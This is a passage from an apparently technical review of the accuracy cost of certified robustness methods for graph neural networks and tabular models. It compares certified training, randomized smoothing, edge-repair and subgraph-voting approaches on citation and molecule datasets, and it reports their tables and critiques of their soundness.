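The existing tests use attacks. Djilani and colleagues let an attacker change loan applications within the rules of the dataset and measured how often the models still recognized the class the attacker wanted to hide. The rate was 8.5% for TabPFNv2 and 10.2% for TabICL, compared with 52.6% for the most robust conventional network. Replacing some labeled rows with attacked versions raised one foundation model's rate from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%. A conventional network with adversarial training reached 81.5%.

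Smoothing is the most obvious way to certify these models because it requires only their predictions. The noise would have to suit both categorical and numerical values, and Li's results suggest that a model not trained on noisy rows may lose most of its accuracy. These models learn from the rows they are given, so including noisy rows might help, but this would leave less room for ordinary examples. In the tests by Djilani and colleagues, the models could accept at most 10,000 rows.

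## How much accuracy does certified training cost a graph network?

In the two main studies of certified training for graph neural networks (GNNs), test performance ranged from 2 percentage points below normal training to 3 points above it. Both studies used citation graphs and networks with a single hidden layer, and the attacker could either change words or remove edges. Certificates against tampered training data can reduce accuracy far more, to just over 20% in one test on a citation graph.

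### Predicting topics from a few labels

In a citation graph, an edge links two papers when one cites the other, and each paper's features record which words from a fixed vocabulary it contains. The network learns from the known topics of a small share of the papers and must predict the topics of the rest. During training, it can also see the words and citations of the unlabeled papers.

Papers often cite others on the same topic, so a GNN mixes each paper's features with those of its neighbors. In a graph convolutional network (GCN), a common type of GNN, each layer computes

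H′ = ReLU(ÂHW + b),

where H holds the current values for every paper, W and b are learned, and Â contains the mixing weights. If papers i and j are linked and have dᵢ and dⱼ neighbors, the weight between them is 1/√((dᵢ + 1)(dⱼ + 1)). The last layer omits the ReLU. In a group of papers with four neighbors each, every paper gets a weight of one fifth in its own mixture and in each neighbor's. Changing a word in a neighboring paper then affects the layer's output for a paper as much as changing the same word in the paper itself.

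A GCN with one hidden layer mixes information between neighboring papers twice, so its prediction for a paper depends on all papers up to two citations away. An attacker can try to change that prediction by editing any of them.

### Bounding the effect of changed words

*Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced the first certificates for GNNs. The attacker may add or delete up to q words in each paper and up to Q in total across the papers that influence the prediction. Zügner and Günnemann set q to 1% of the vocabulary, or about 29 words on Cora-ML, 37 on Citeseer and 5 on PubMed. They mostly set Q to 12, so the limit per paper matters only on PubMed. If ten Citeseer papers influence a prediction, the attacker can still choose 12 changes in about 10⁴⁶ ways.

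To avoid checking every combination of word changes, the method replaces each ReLU with linear limits. If a ReLU's input x can lie between −1 and 2, its output must be at least 0, at least x and at most 2(x + 1)/3. If the input can't change sign, no approximation is needed. These limits give a lower bound on the margin, and each word change has a fixed maximum effect on that bound. The worst case is therefore the Q most damaging changes, with no more than q from any one paper.

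Suppose a paper's predicted topic scores at least 2.0 above a rival topic before any change. Changing single words in the paper itself could lower this bound by 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and changing words in the only other paper within reach could lower it by 0.4 and 0.2. If an attacker can change at most q = 2 words per paper and Q = 3 in total, the worst attack lowers the bound by 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.5. The margin stays at or above 0.5, so the prediction is certified. A larger total budget would allow only one more change, worth 0.2, because of the limit per paper.

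The calculation also allows fractional changes, such as a word that is half present. Zügner and Günnemann prove that this does not loosen the bound, because at least one worst case always consists of whole changes. The bound is loose only because of the ReLUs.

The method also tests the worst changes it finds on the real network, which often proves that a prediction is not robust. For a normally trained network on Citeseer with Q = 12, it certified 17% of papers and found successful attacks on about two thirds, leaving roughly a sixth undecided. On Cora-ML, it certified 54% and found successful attacks on about a quarter.

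Better verifiers have added few certificates. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (Chen, Marussy and colleagues, 2024) compares three methods on pretrained GCNs. The table shows the share of papers certified against ten word changes.

| Method | Citeseer | Cora | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 2.1% | 13.7% | 2.2% |
| Zügner and Günnemann's bound | 21.4% | 55.0% | 12.9% |
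| Polyhedra (linear bounds on every value) | 21.6% | 55.2% | 13.6% |

Interval bounds do badly even on such shallow networks. The polyhedra method improves on the 2019 bound by less than a point on all three graphs. Certifying most of the remaining papers would probably require a different network rather than a better proof.

### Using unlabeled papers in training

Zügner and Günnemann tested three kinds of certified training. The first, robust cross-entropy, applies the usual classification loss to the guaranteed margins instead of the ordinary scores. This loss keeps rewarding larger margins even after a prediction is certified, which can make the network overconfident.

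Their alternative, the robust hinge loss, stops at a target margin M. For each rival topic, it adds

max(0, M − guaranteed margin)

to the normal loss. For labeled papers M is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, which corresponds to 90% confidence over a single rival in the worst case. If the guaranteed margin is 1.5, the penalty is 0.7. Once the margin reaches 2.2, only the normal loss remains.

The third version extends this penalty to unlabeled papers. Since their topics are unknown, the penalty is meant to keep the network's current predictions stable. The target margin is lower, log(0.6/0.4) or about 0.4, because many of these predictions are wrong and the network should not become too confident in them. Training starts with only the labeled papers and adds the unlabeled ones once the network has converged.

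Zügner and Günnemann labeled 10% of the papers in each graph and tested on the other 90%. Their GCNs had one hidden layer with 32 values per paper. They trained the certified networks with Q = 12 and averaged the results over five random choices of labeled papers.

| Graph and training | Accuracy, labeled papers | Accuracy, unlabeled papers | Certified at Q = 12 | Average largest certified Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
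| Citeseer, normal | 100% | 67% | 17% | 6.8 |
| Citeseer, robust cross-entropy | 99% | 69% | 58% | 18.6 |
| Citeseer, robust hinge | 99% | 68% | 54% | 15.5 |
| Citeseer, hinge with unlabeled | 99% | 68% | 76% | 18.5 |
| Cora-ML, normal | 100% | 83% | 54% | 16.4 |
| Cora-ML, robust cross-entropy | 100% | 83% | 77% | 38.6 |
| Cora-ML, robust hinge | 100% | 83% | 74% | 32.5 |
| Cora-ML, hinge with unlabeled | 100% | 83% | 91% | 35.6 |
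| PubMed, normal | 99% | 86% | 15% | 5.8 |
| PubMed, robust cross-entropy | 88% | 84% | 62% | 50.7 |
| PubMed, robust hinge | 90% | 85% | 62% | 48.6 |
| PubMed, hinge with unlabeled | 90% | 86% | 63% | 47.6 |

The relevant clean accuracy, measured on unlabeled papers, rose by 1 to 2 points on Citeseer, did not change on Cora-ML and fell by 0 to 2 points on PubMed. Compared with using the hinge loss on labeled papers alone, including the unlabeled papers in training raised the certified share by 22 points on Citeseer and 17 on Cora-ML without lowering accuracy.

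The certified share counts every prediction that no permitted change can alter, including wrong ones, so it can be higher than certified accuracy. On Citeseer, the network trained with unlabeled papers was right for about 71% of all papers, labeled and unlabeled, but 76% had certificates. At least 5% of papers therefore had a wrong prediction that was certified, and certified accuracy could be between 47% and 71%. Training the network on its own predictions can increase the number of certified mistakes, because it makes wrong predictions more stable too.

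### Why only training accuracy falls

When Zügner and Günnemann raised Q from 12 to 48 in training on Citeseer, accuracy fell from 99% to 87% on labeled papers but only from 68% to 66% on unlabeled papers.

They attribute the small drop on unlabeled papers to the normal loss, which remains part of the objective. The normal loss can explain at most part of this, because it applies only to the labeled papers, where accuracy fell by 12 points.

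Overfitting probably explains more. Citeseer has about 330 labeled papers and a vocabulary of 3,703 words, so a normal network can get every labeled paper right by relying on a few words that happen to set it apart. An attacker allowed 48 changes can delete those words and add misleading ones, so certified training penalizes the network for relying on such words. The network then gets more of its training papers wrong but loses little accuracy on other papers, because those words were little help there.

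PubMed shows the same pattern at Q = 12. Accuracy on labeled papers fell from 99% to 90%, close to the 86% on unlabeled papers. Accuracy on unlabeled papers did not rise, so the network memorized less but did not get better at classifying new papers. Zügner and Günnemann nevertheless take the drop in labeled accuracy as a sign that their method can improve generalization.

### When the attacker changes the edges

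Changing an edge alters how the network mixes information, and the effect is harder to bound than that of changing its inputs. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, made the problem manageable by choosing a model that separates scoring from mixing. An ordinary network first scores each paper from its own words. The model then averages these scores over the graph, with weights from personalized PageRank, a variant of Google's method for ranking web pages.

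The weights come from a random walk that starts at the paper to be classified. At each step, the walker follows a random edge with probability α or returns to the start with probability 1 − α. A paper's weight is the share of time the walker spends there:

Π = (1 − α)(I − αD⁻¹A)⁻¹,

where A records the edges, D the number of edges leaving each paper, and I is the identity matrix. Each row of Π contains the weights for one paper's prediction.

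Suppose paper T links to papers A and B, both of which link only to T. For the correct topic, T's own margin is 0.2, A's is 1.0 and B's is −0.8. With α = 0.5, the walker spends two thirds of its time at T and a sixth at each of the others, so T's final margin is 0.17. If an attacker removes the link from T to A, all of A's weight moves to B, T's final margin falls to −0.13 and the prediction changes.

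With α = 0.2, the walker spends five sixths of its time at T, and the margin after the attack is still 0.03. Bojchevski and Günnemann found the same effect in their experiments, where lowering α made many more predictions robust and never reduced accuracy by more than about 0.5 points. They recommend setting α as low as accuracy allows.

The certificate treats each edge as either fixed, meaning the attacker cannot touch it, or fragile, meaning the attacker can switch it on or off. Fragile edges may include ones that don't exist yet. A local budget limits the changes at each paper in the graph, and an optional global budget limits the total.

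With local budgets only, Bojchevski and Günnemann can find the exact worst case. Their algorithm treats the rival topic's lead at each paper as a reward for visiting it. It calculates the expected reward from every paper, makes the edge changes that raise it most within each local budget, and repeats until no change helps. The best changes are the same wherever the walk starts, so one run per pair of topics covers the whole graph. Because the worst case is exact, every paper without a certificate has a proven successful attack. Adding a global budget makes the exact problem NP-hard, so they use a linear program to compute a lower bound on the margin, which may leave some papers undecided.

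### Training against removed citations

Finding the exact worst case also simplifies training, which can then treat the most damaging graph as fixed and adjust the papers' scores in proportion to their PageRank weights in that graph. Bojchevski and Günnemann tried robust cross-entropy and a hinge penalty added to the normal loss, and they applied both only to labeled papers.

Robust training raised the share of certified papers by about 13 percentage points at the budget used in training. On Citeseer, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.70 with normal training to 0.72 with robust cross-entropy and 0.73 with the hinge penalty. Robust cross-entropy gave more certificates than the hinge penalty.

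The attacker in this test could only remove links. The budget allowed the removal of all but one of a paper's links, but Bojchevski and Günnemann also protected a spanning tree, a set of links that keeps all the papers connected. Their version of Citeseer has 2,110 papers and 3,668 links, and a spanning tree needs 2,109 of those links, so the attacker could not remove 57% of them. An attacker who could also add links would be much stronger. Bojchevski and Günnemann certified far fewer predictions from normally trained networks against such an attacker, and they don't report robust training against one.

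### Is the cost really close to zero?

The two studies suggest that certified training lowers accuracy slightly, but they don't show exactly how much. Zügner and Günnemann round accuracy to whole points, so two networks listed at 83% could differ by almost a point. One point is about 30 test papers on Citeseer, 27 on Cora-ML and 177 on PubMed, so PubMed is the most precise test. It is also the only one of the three graphs where any kind of certified training lowered accuracy. With robust cross-entropy, its error rate rose from 14% to 16%.

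The choice of labeled papers adds further uncertainty, because Bojchevski and Günnemann trained on only 20 per topic and a few unusual ones could noticeably change the result. Both studies average over five random splits, but neither reports how much accuracy varied between splits. If F1 is close to accuracy, the F1 gain of 2 to 3 points on Citeseer corresponds to roughly 40 to 60 test papers.

All the reported gains come from Citeseer, which also has the weakest baseline. In Zügner and Günnemann's test, the normal network classified all of its training papers correctly but only 67% of the others, so anything that reduced overfitting could have helped. Stronger regularization (penalties that discourage a network from memorizing its training data) might also have raised the normal network's accuracy, in which case the gain would not come from robustness itself. Neither study reports a comparison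 with a more strongly regularized normal network.

Keeping the normal loss in the objective doesn't alone explain why accuracy drops so little. Robust cross-entropy leaves that loss out, yet it gave the highest accuracy on Citeseer and matched normal training on Cora-ML. The versions with the normal loss did better only on PubMed, by 1 to 2 points.

A more serious limit is that the networks are shallow. With one hidden layer, the bounds have little room to loosen, and the PageRank model needs no bounds for local budgets. In text models, interval bounds became far looser with each added layer, so these results are weak evidence about certified training for deeper GNNs. Still, a shallow GCN is not a weak baseline on these graphs, and Zügner and Günnemann chose it because it had outperformed many more complicated models.

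The obvious baseline for edge changes is a network that ignores the edges and classifies each paper by its own words. *EvA* (2025), a study of attacks on graphs, uses such a network because no edge change can affect it. The network's certified accuracy therefore equals its clean accuracy for any budget, without special training. A certified GNN is useful against edge attacks only if its certified accuracy is higher than this baseline's. Bojchevski and Günnemann found that certified accuracy on Citeseer stayed fairly close to clean accuracy for small budgets and fell gradually for larger ones, but they did not compare it with this baseline.

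### Edge certificates for other networks

The PageRank method does not apply to GCNs, which mix information between layers. *Certifiable Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks under Structure Perturbations* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) gives a certificate for GCNs against an attacker who may have inserted edges. It proves that deleting any permitted number of edges from the observed graph would not change the prediction, so the original graph must give the same prediction.

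Deleting an edge also changes the mixing weights of the remaining edges, because these weights depend on the number of neighbors. The method therefore works out which weights the budget allows and repeatedly splits the problem into smaller parts until it either proves the prediction robust or can no longer do so. Zügner and Günnemann (2020) certified up to twice as many nodes this way as with a standard linear relaxation. Even so, deleting a single edge could change the predicted topic of up to 11% of papers in Cora-ML.

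They also compared training methods and found that adversarial training did not seem to help. Only their 2019 training against word changes produced more certificates on all three citation graphs. This suggests that the training in the table above, which loses little accuracy, also protects against some edge changes, although the comparison does not report clean accuracy.

Later studies have mostly improved verification. Hojny, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening*, verified GraphSAGE networks, which add up information from a node's neighbors. For citation graphs, they considered only edge removal, because allowing additions would have made the problem too large. For small graphs such as molecules, they allowed both. They ran 1,589 tests on MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules, with different limits on the number of edges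 changed. Only 44 tests ended in a proof of robustness, and nearly all the others ended in a successful attack.

*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) extends exact verification to networks that take the average or the maximum over neighbors. On two fraud-detection graphs built from Amazon and Yelp data, changing a single feature could flip up to 75.8% of the predictions tested. Username length, for example, is easy to manipulate, and when the attacker could set it to any value from 1 to 10, predictions changed for 29.1% of the Amazon nodes.

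No verifier can certify predictions that an attack can flip, so fraud detection needs a more robust network. The accuracy lost in training one may differ from the loss on citation graphs. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) notes that certified methods for graphs still cover only restricted attacks and modest perturbation budgets.

### When the training data may be tampered with

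All the certificates above cover only attacks made after training. An attacker who can alter the training data, for example by changing some labels, can affect every prediction. One defense divides the labels or edges into k parts, trains a separate network on each and takes a majority vote. A changed label affects only one network, so it can reduce the winner's lead by at most two votes. If 80 of 100 networks vote for one topic and 20 for another, changing any 29 labels cannot change the result.

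Dividing the training data into more parts allows stronger certificates, but each network then learns from less data. Accuracy can drop sharply on a citation graph with few labels. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports that clean accuracy on Cora-ML fell to just over 20% when the labels were divided into 100 parts. When the edges were divided instead, accuracy fell below that of a network that ignores edges if there were more than about 30 parts.

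Much of this loss is avoidable. The same study predicted missing edges and used the networks' own predictions as additional labels, which generally restored clean accuracy to 70–80% and raised certified accuracy.

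## How much accuracy does randomized smoothing cost a graph network?

Randomized smoothing lowered the clean accuracy of standard graph convolutional networks (GCNs) by 34 to 49 percentage points when the noise both deleted and added edges. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) measured these losses on three citation graphs. On two of them, a more flexible network with adversarial training lost only 1 to 8 points. Noise that only deletes edges probably lowers accuracy by a few points, so most of the loss comes from the added edges.

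### Why equal flip rates destroy a graph

Randomized smoothing treats a graph as a list of yes-or-no entries, one for each pair of nodes, recording whether an edge connects them. The simplest noise flips each entry with the same probability. A graph with 3,000 nodes and 5,000 edges has about 4.5 million pairs, so a flip rate of 1% deletes about 50 real edges and adds about 45,000 false ones, or roughly nine for every real edge that remains.

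Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, make the same calculation for Cora-ML. At a flip rate of 1%, each paper gains about 28 random links, compared with an average of 6 real ones. A much lower rate would leave the graph mostly intact but certify almost nothing, because the noise has to be strong enough to hide an attacker's changes.

Equal flip rates do less damage to word features. An average Cora-ML paper contains about 51 of the 2,879 vocabulary words, so a 1% flip rate adds about 28 false words, still fewer than the real ones.

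### Deleting often, adding rarely

Bojchevski and colleagues therefore use two rates, a method they call sparsity-aware smoothing. Their noise deletes each existing edge with probability p₋ and adds each missing one with a much smaller probability p₊. The noise affects unchanged edges the same way in the original and attacked graphs, so the certificate depends only on the edges that the attacker changes. The calculation therefore takes no longer for a large graph than for a small one.

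Additions and deletions now need separate limits, as the case p₊ = 0 shows. Suppose the attacker deletes r edges. As with deleted words in text, only the votes from copies that still contain one of those edges are at risk. Their share is 1 − p₋^r, so the prediction is safe if

vote margin > 1 − p₋^r.

If the attacker adds r edges, a share 1 − p₋^r of the attacked graph's copies contain at least one edge that appears in no copy of the original. The votes on the original graph reveal nothing about how the network classifies such copies, so the proof has to assume that they all go to the strongest rival. The condition becomes

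vote margin > p₋^(−r) − 1.

With p₋ = 0.8, a vote of 95% to 5% certifies ten deletions but only two additions. Even a unanimous vote certifies at most three additions. Certifying more additions requires noise that deletes a larger share of edges or also adds edges.

The two rates allow much larger certificates than a single rate. The table shows the average number of word changes per paper that Bojchevski and colleagues could certify for a GCN.

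| Chance of adding a word | Chance of deleting a word | Certified deletions | Certified additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 1% | 60% | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| 1% | 80% | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| 0% | 80% | 18.66 | 2.14 |

For word noise, clean accuracy differed by at most 2% between the settings tested, and some smoothed networks were more accurate than the unsmoothed one. The effect has been compared to dropout, which randomly blanks out inputs during training to prevent overfitting. Light deletion had a similar effect on some text classifiers. Edge noise was more harmful, and accuracy fell as either rate rose.

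### Losses with edge noise

Gosch and colleagues deleted each edge with a probability of 60% and added each missing one with a probability of 1%. Even at 1%, the false links far outnumber the real ones in a citation graph. In a noisy copy of Cora-ML, an average paper has about 2 real links and 28 false ones. A GCN then gives the paper's own words about 3% of the weight in each mixing step, compared with about 15% without the noise, and gives almost 90% to randomly chosen papers.

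The table compares the GCN with GPRGNN, a network that can adjust how much it relies on the graph. The certified columns show accuracy against one added edge. Adversarial training used attacks that changed up to 20% of the edges, with or without a limit on how many could change at each paper.

| Network and training | Citeseer, unsmoothed | Citeseer, smoothed | Citeseer, certified | Cora, unsmoothed | Cora, smoothed | Cora, certified |
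|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, normal | 72.0% | 38.3% | 15.6% | 79.9% | 30.9% | 19.9% |
| GPRGNN, normal | 74.2% | 56.2% | 50.2% | 81.8% | 51.5% | 45.5% |
| GPRGNN, adversarial, limit per paper | 73.7% | 72.3% | 71.1% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 71.3% |
| GPRGNN, adversarial, no limit per paper | 72.6% | 71.2% | 70.9% | 79.9% | 76.4% | 75.6% |

On Cora-ML, smoothing lowered the GCN's accuracy from 82.5% to 37.6% and the normally trained GPRGNN's from 83.5% to 63.0%. Each figure is an average over three random data splits. On Citeseer, the smoothed GCN's accuracy varied widely between splits, so its 34-point loss is a rough estimate.

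The architecture explains much of the improvement. Like the PageRank model, GPRGNN scores each paper from its own words before combining the scores over the graph:

final scores = γ₀H + γ₁LH + γ₂L²H + …,

where H holds the papers' own scores, L mixes each paper's scores with those of its neighbors, and training sets the weights γ. A large γ₀ lets the network rely on a paper's own words when its links are unreliable. A GCN can't do this because its mixing weights are fixed. Adversarial training therefore did little for the GCN, whose smoothed accuracy on Citeseer was 35.3% with the limit per paper and 42.5% without it.

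Another defense, Soft Median, resists false links by reducing the influence of neighbors that differ greatly from the rest. Without adversarial training, its accuracy on Citeseer was 63.5% after smoothing, 9.4 points lower than without smoothing.

The adversarially trained networks also lost little accuracy for a less impressive reason, which is that GPRGNN learned to almost ignore the graph. It did so because the attacker in training had no limit per paper and could replace all of a paper's links. The network's largest weights were γ₀ and γ₂, followed by γ₄, and after an even number of steps, much of the information that returns to a paper is its own. Neither edge noise nor an attack on edges has much effect on a network that barely uses them, so its certified accuracy on Citeseer fell only from 71.2% with no changes to 70.4% with four added edges.

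With the limit, which let the attacker change up to half as many links as a paper had, GPRGNN used the graph more. On Cora, this made the unsmoothed network 2.5 points more accurate, but smoothing then lowered its accuracy by 7.7 points instead of 3.5.

Gosch and colleagues kept the test papers out of the training graph. They point out that if a network has already seen the test papers and their links, a defender can get perfect robustness by storing the clean graph and using it in place of the attacked one. The near-zero accuracy losses under certified training come from tests where the network had already seen both, so the easier test may explain part of the gap between those results and the losses from smoothing.

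Training on noisy graphs might also have reduced the accuracy loss. Bojchevski and colleagues trained their networks this way, while Gosch and colleagues appear to have smoothed networks trained without this noise. Training on copies with word noise raised the share of certified papers only slightly, but edge noise changes the input much more.

### Noise that only deletes edges

In *AuditVotes*, Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained GCNs on the same noise they later used for smoothing. With 80% of the edges deleted and none added, the smoothed networks had a clean accuracy of 70.0% on Citeseer, 78.1% on Cora-ML and 78.8% on PubMed. The unsmoothed GCNs of Gosch and colleagues reached 72.0%, 82.5% and 77.4%.

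This suggests a loss of about 2 points on Citeseer and 4 on Cora-ML, and no loss on PubMed. The true losses are probably somewhat larger, because Lai and colleagues labeled 50 papers per topic and Gosch and colleagues only 20, and an unsmoothed GCN would probably be more accurate with 50.

Deletion noise also works for networks that learn without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network on two altered versions of each graph, so that it gives the same node similar vectors in both and gives other nodes different ones. A separate classifier then predicts labels from the vectors. *Certifiably Robust Graph Contrastive Learning* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) smooths such a network by randomly dropping edges. It adds no edges because false ones hurt accuracy, particularly in large, sparse graphs.

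Without labels there is no correct class to certify. Lin and colleagues instead certify that a node's vector stays closer to that of a similar node than to those of dissimilar ones, and they show that this guarantee carries over to the classifier. To do so, they convert the similarity s between two vectors into the probability that the nodes belong together,

exp(−((1 − s)/a)^σ),

where a and σ are the parameters of a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values. Here σ is not the noise level. The guarantee is therefore only as reliable as this conversion.

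On a large citation graph from the Open Graph Benchmark, their method reached a certified accuracy of 43.96% against up to ten added edges, so its clean accuracy must be at least that high. An unsmoothed GPRGNN trained with labels reached 71.9% clean accuracy on this graph in tests by Gosch and colleagues. Smoothing and training without labels therefore lowered clean accuracy by at most 28 points combined.

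The share of edges the noise deletes determines both accuracy and how large the certificate can be. Under the condition for added edges above, even a unanimous vote certifies against ten added edges only if the noise deletes more than 93% of the edges. At that rate, a paper with 15 citations would keep one on average. A unanimous vote can certify against a single added edge if the noise deletes slightly more than half.

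### Repairing the noisy graph

If false edges cause most of the loss, removing them before classification should restore accuracy. *AuditVotes* chooses which edges to remove by comparing the words in papers, since papers that cite each other tend to share vocabulary. The simplest version divides the number of words that two papers share by the number that appear in either. If two papers contain 50 words each and share 20, their similarity is 20/80, or 25%.

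A learned version, SimAug, compares the papers' word lists several times, weighting the words differently each time, and averages the results. It learns weights that help distinguish real links from missing ones.

The noise rates are known, so the repair step can estimate how many edges the noise added and deleted. It removes about as many edges as the noise added, choosing those between the least similar papers, and adds about as many edges between similar papers as the noise deleted. The certificate remains valid because smoothing works with any base classifier, including the repair step and the GCN combined. The noise doesn't change the papers' words, so the method computes all the similarities once and reuses them for every noisy copy.

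The table shows results for the GCN with and without SimAug. Certified accuracy is against 20 deletions in the first three rows and 20 additions in the last three.

| Graph and noise | GCN, clean | GCN, certified | With repair, clean | With repair, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer, 80% deleted | 70.0% | 51.7% | 73.8% | 60.8% |
| Cora-ML, 80% deleted | 78.1% | 48.8% | 79.3% | 61.4% |
| PubMed, 80% deleted | 78.8% | 58.7% | 80.0% | 66.2% |
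| Citeseer, 60% deleted, 20% added | 14.7% | 14.7% | 70.9% | 70.9% |
| Cora-ML, 60% deleted, 20% added | 14.0% | 14.0% | 75.0% | 71.2% |
| PubMed, 60% deleted, 20% added | – | – | 80.0% | 80.0% |

With 20% of the missing edges added, a noisy copy of Cora-ML has almost 250 false edges for every real one. The GCN without repair probably gave every paper the same topic, since its certified accuracy equals its clean accuracy regardless of the number of changes. The noisy PubMed graph did not fit in memory.

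Lai and colleagues report that *AuditVotes* improves clean accuracy on Cora-ML by 437.1%, but that gain is relative to the failed GCN. An unsmoothed GCN is a more useful baseline. Compared with the one trained by Gosch and colleagues, the repaired network with added edges loses about 1 point of accuracy on Citeseer and 7.5 on Cora-ML, and gains 2.6 on PubMed.

The repair works because the papers' words contain much of the information that the noise destroys. In the original Cora-ML graph, 85% of links join papers on the same topic. In the noisy graph only 17% do, which is about what chance would give with seven topics. After the repair 92% do, more than in the original graph. The repaired links depend heavily on the papers' words, which helps to explain why 20 added citations hardly lower certified accuracy.

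The repair therefore contributes less when the features are missing or uninformative, as Lai and colleagues acknowledge. The certificate also assumes that the attacker changes only edges. An attacker who can also edit the text of papers could influence which links the repair step keeps.

### Discarding uncertain votes

*AuditVotes* also ignores votes in which the GCN's confidence is low, which for deletion noise means 50% or less. On Citeseer, this raised the plain smoothed GCN's clean accuracy from 70.0% to 74.8% and its reported certified accuracy against 20 deletions from 51.7% to 61.3%.

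The filter does raise clean accuracy, but the certificates are unsound. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, explain that a class's vote share now measures its share of only the copies that pass the filter. If the filter discards nine out of ten copies and a class gets 90% of the remaining votes, that class has won only 9% of all copies. An attack can change how many copies pass, and the usual formula does not account for this.

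The error also affects the proof for graphs. Suppose the noise deletes 80% of edges, and the GCN confidently predicts topic A whenever one particular link survives. Among the copies without that link, it confidently predicts topic B in 1% and is not confident in the rest. Topic A wins 20% of all copies and B 0.8%, so A has 96% of the votes that count. The formula certifies this prediction against one deletion, but if an attacker deletes that link, every vote that counts goes to B.

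A sound certificate has to count the discarded copies. In this example, A leads B by 19.2% of all copies, just below the 20% required to certify the prediction against one deletion, so the prediction is not certified.

Khilji and colleagues tested the image version of *AuditVotes* on 128 selected images and confirmed that 12 of them changed label within the claimed radius. For CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5, the flawed formula gave a certified accuracy of 60.07%. A sound calculation for the same filtered classifier gave 32.02%, lower than the 39.17% for smoothing without a filter.

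They did not test the graph version, so the size of its error is unknown. The error matters most for deletion noise, where the filter had the largest effect. For noise that adds edges, the filter combined with SimAug changed certified accuracy by at most 1.7 points. The table above shows results without the filter.

### Voting over subgraphs

Another way to certify a graph network is to divide the edges into fixed groups instead of altering them at random. GNNCert, a 2024 method, assigns each edge to a group with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns the names of the two linked papers into a group number. Each group forms a subgraph with all the papers but only a fraction of the edges. The same network classifies a paper in every subgraph, and a majority vote decides the paper's label.

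As when the training data is divided, each changed edge affects only one vote. With 20 subgraphs, a class that wins 17 to 3 stays in the majority after any six edge changes. The method doesn't use sampling, so the certificate can't be false by chance. Certifying a prediction also takes only 20 classifications instead of thousands.

Lai and colleagues compared GNNCert with smoothing by 80% deletion on Cora-ML. The table shows certified accuracy by the number of edges the attacker deletes. GNNCert's figures apply equally to added edges.

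| Method | Clean | 3 deletions | 5 deletions | 7 deletions | 10 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNCert | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.3% | 65.1% | 5.7% |
| GNNCert with SimAug | 77.0% | 76.6% | 76.5% | 74.2% | 6.9% |
| Smoothing | 78.1% | 71.3% | 65.1% | 59.6% | 54.9% |
| Smoothing with SimAug | 79.3% | 73.8% | 70.4% | 68.5% | 66.0% |

GNNCert's clean accuracy is about 14 points lower than that of the unsmoothed GCN of Gosch and colleagues, or 5.5 points lower with the repair step. Its certificates end at ten changes because that many can turn even a unanimous vote of 20 into a tie.

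The loss is large because each subgraph has only about 400 links for 2,810 papers. A paper with nine links or fewer has none in at least 11 of the 20 subgraphs. In those subgraphs, the GCN can use only the paper's own words, so it predicts the same topic each time, and that topic wins the vote. Most papers in Cora-ML have fewer than three links, so GNNCert without the repair step predicts the topic of nearly all papers in the dataset from their words alone.

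GNNCert's 68.3% is thus a fair estimate of the accuracy of a network that ignores citations. Edge changes cannot affect such a network, so it serves as the baseline. Smoothing without repair beats 68.3% at three deletions but not at five. With SimAug, smoothing still beats it at seven deletions, but only by 0.2 points. A network trained only on words might do better than 68.3%, and smoothing would then help over a narrower range.

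AGNNCert, a 2025 extension, also covers attacks that add or delete nodes or change their features. On a graph of 2.4 million Amazon products in 47 classes, the version that divides the edges into 100 groups had 84.2% clean accuracy and 83.0% certified accuracy against 30 changes. With a simpler repair step, the figures rose to 84.8% and 83.6%. A version that divides the nodes instead had 83.5% on both measures.

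These high figures may have a similar explanation. A product in this graph has about 50 links on average, or one for every two subgraphs. Any product with fewer than 50 links has none in most of the 100 subgraphs, so its own features decide the vote. Without the accuracy of an ordinary GNN on the same graph, it is impossible to tell how much dividing the graph lowers accuracy.

### Classifying whole graphs

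Smoothing also works when the task is to classify a whole graph, such as a molecule. False edges are less of a problem in small graphs because the number of node pairs grows with the square of the number of nodes. A molecule with 18 atoms and 19 bonds has only 134 pairs without a bond, so a 1% chance of adding a bond to each pair gives about one false bond.

Bojchevski and colleagues used much stronger noise on MUTAG, the set of 188 molecules used to predict whether a compound causes mutations in bacteria. They deleted 40% of bonds and added bonds between 20% of the atom pairs that had none. The 18-atom molecule would then have about 11 real bonds and 27 false ones. They could still certify a high share of predictions against both additions and deletions. But that share includes wrong predictions, so it doesn't measure how much the noise reduced accuracy.

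## Are the costs different from those of image classifiers, and why?

Most published accuracy losses for text, audio, tabular and graph models are below 10 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color images in ten classes, certified training lowers accuracy by about 11 points when each pixel value may change by up to 2/255 of its range, and by about 36 points at 8/255. But handwritten-digit classifiers lose less than a point, and some smoothed graph networks lose more than 40. The losses depend more on the task, the permitted changes and the tightness of the bounds than on the type of data.

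### Recent results for images

AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, trains a network on attacked images to match the predictions that an adversarially trained "teacher" makes on the originals. At the same time, it uses interval bounds to keep the network's worst-case loss low. The table compares AD-CERT with training that uses interval bounds alone. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and TinyImageNet contains objects in 200 classes.

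| Dataset and change per pixel | Interval bounds, clean | Interval bounds, certified | AD-CERT, clean | AD-CERT, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.54% | 93.80% | 98.85% | 93.98% |
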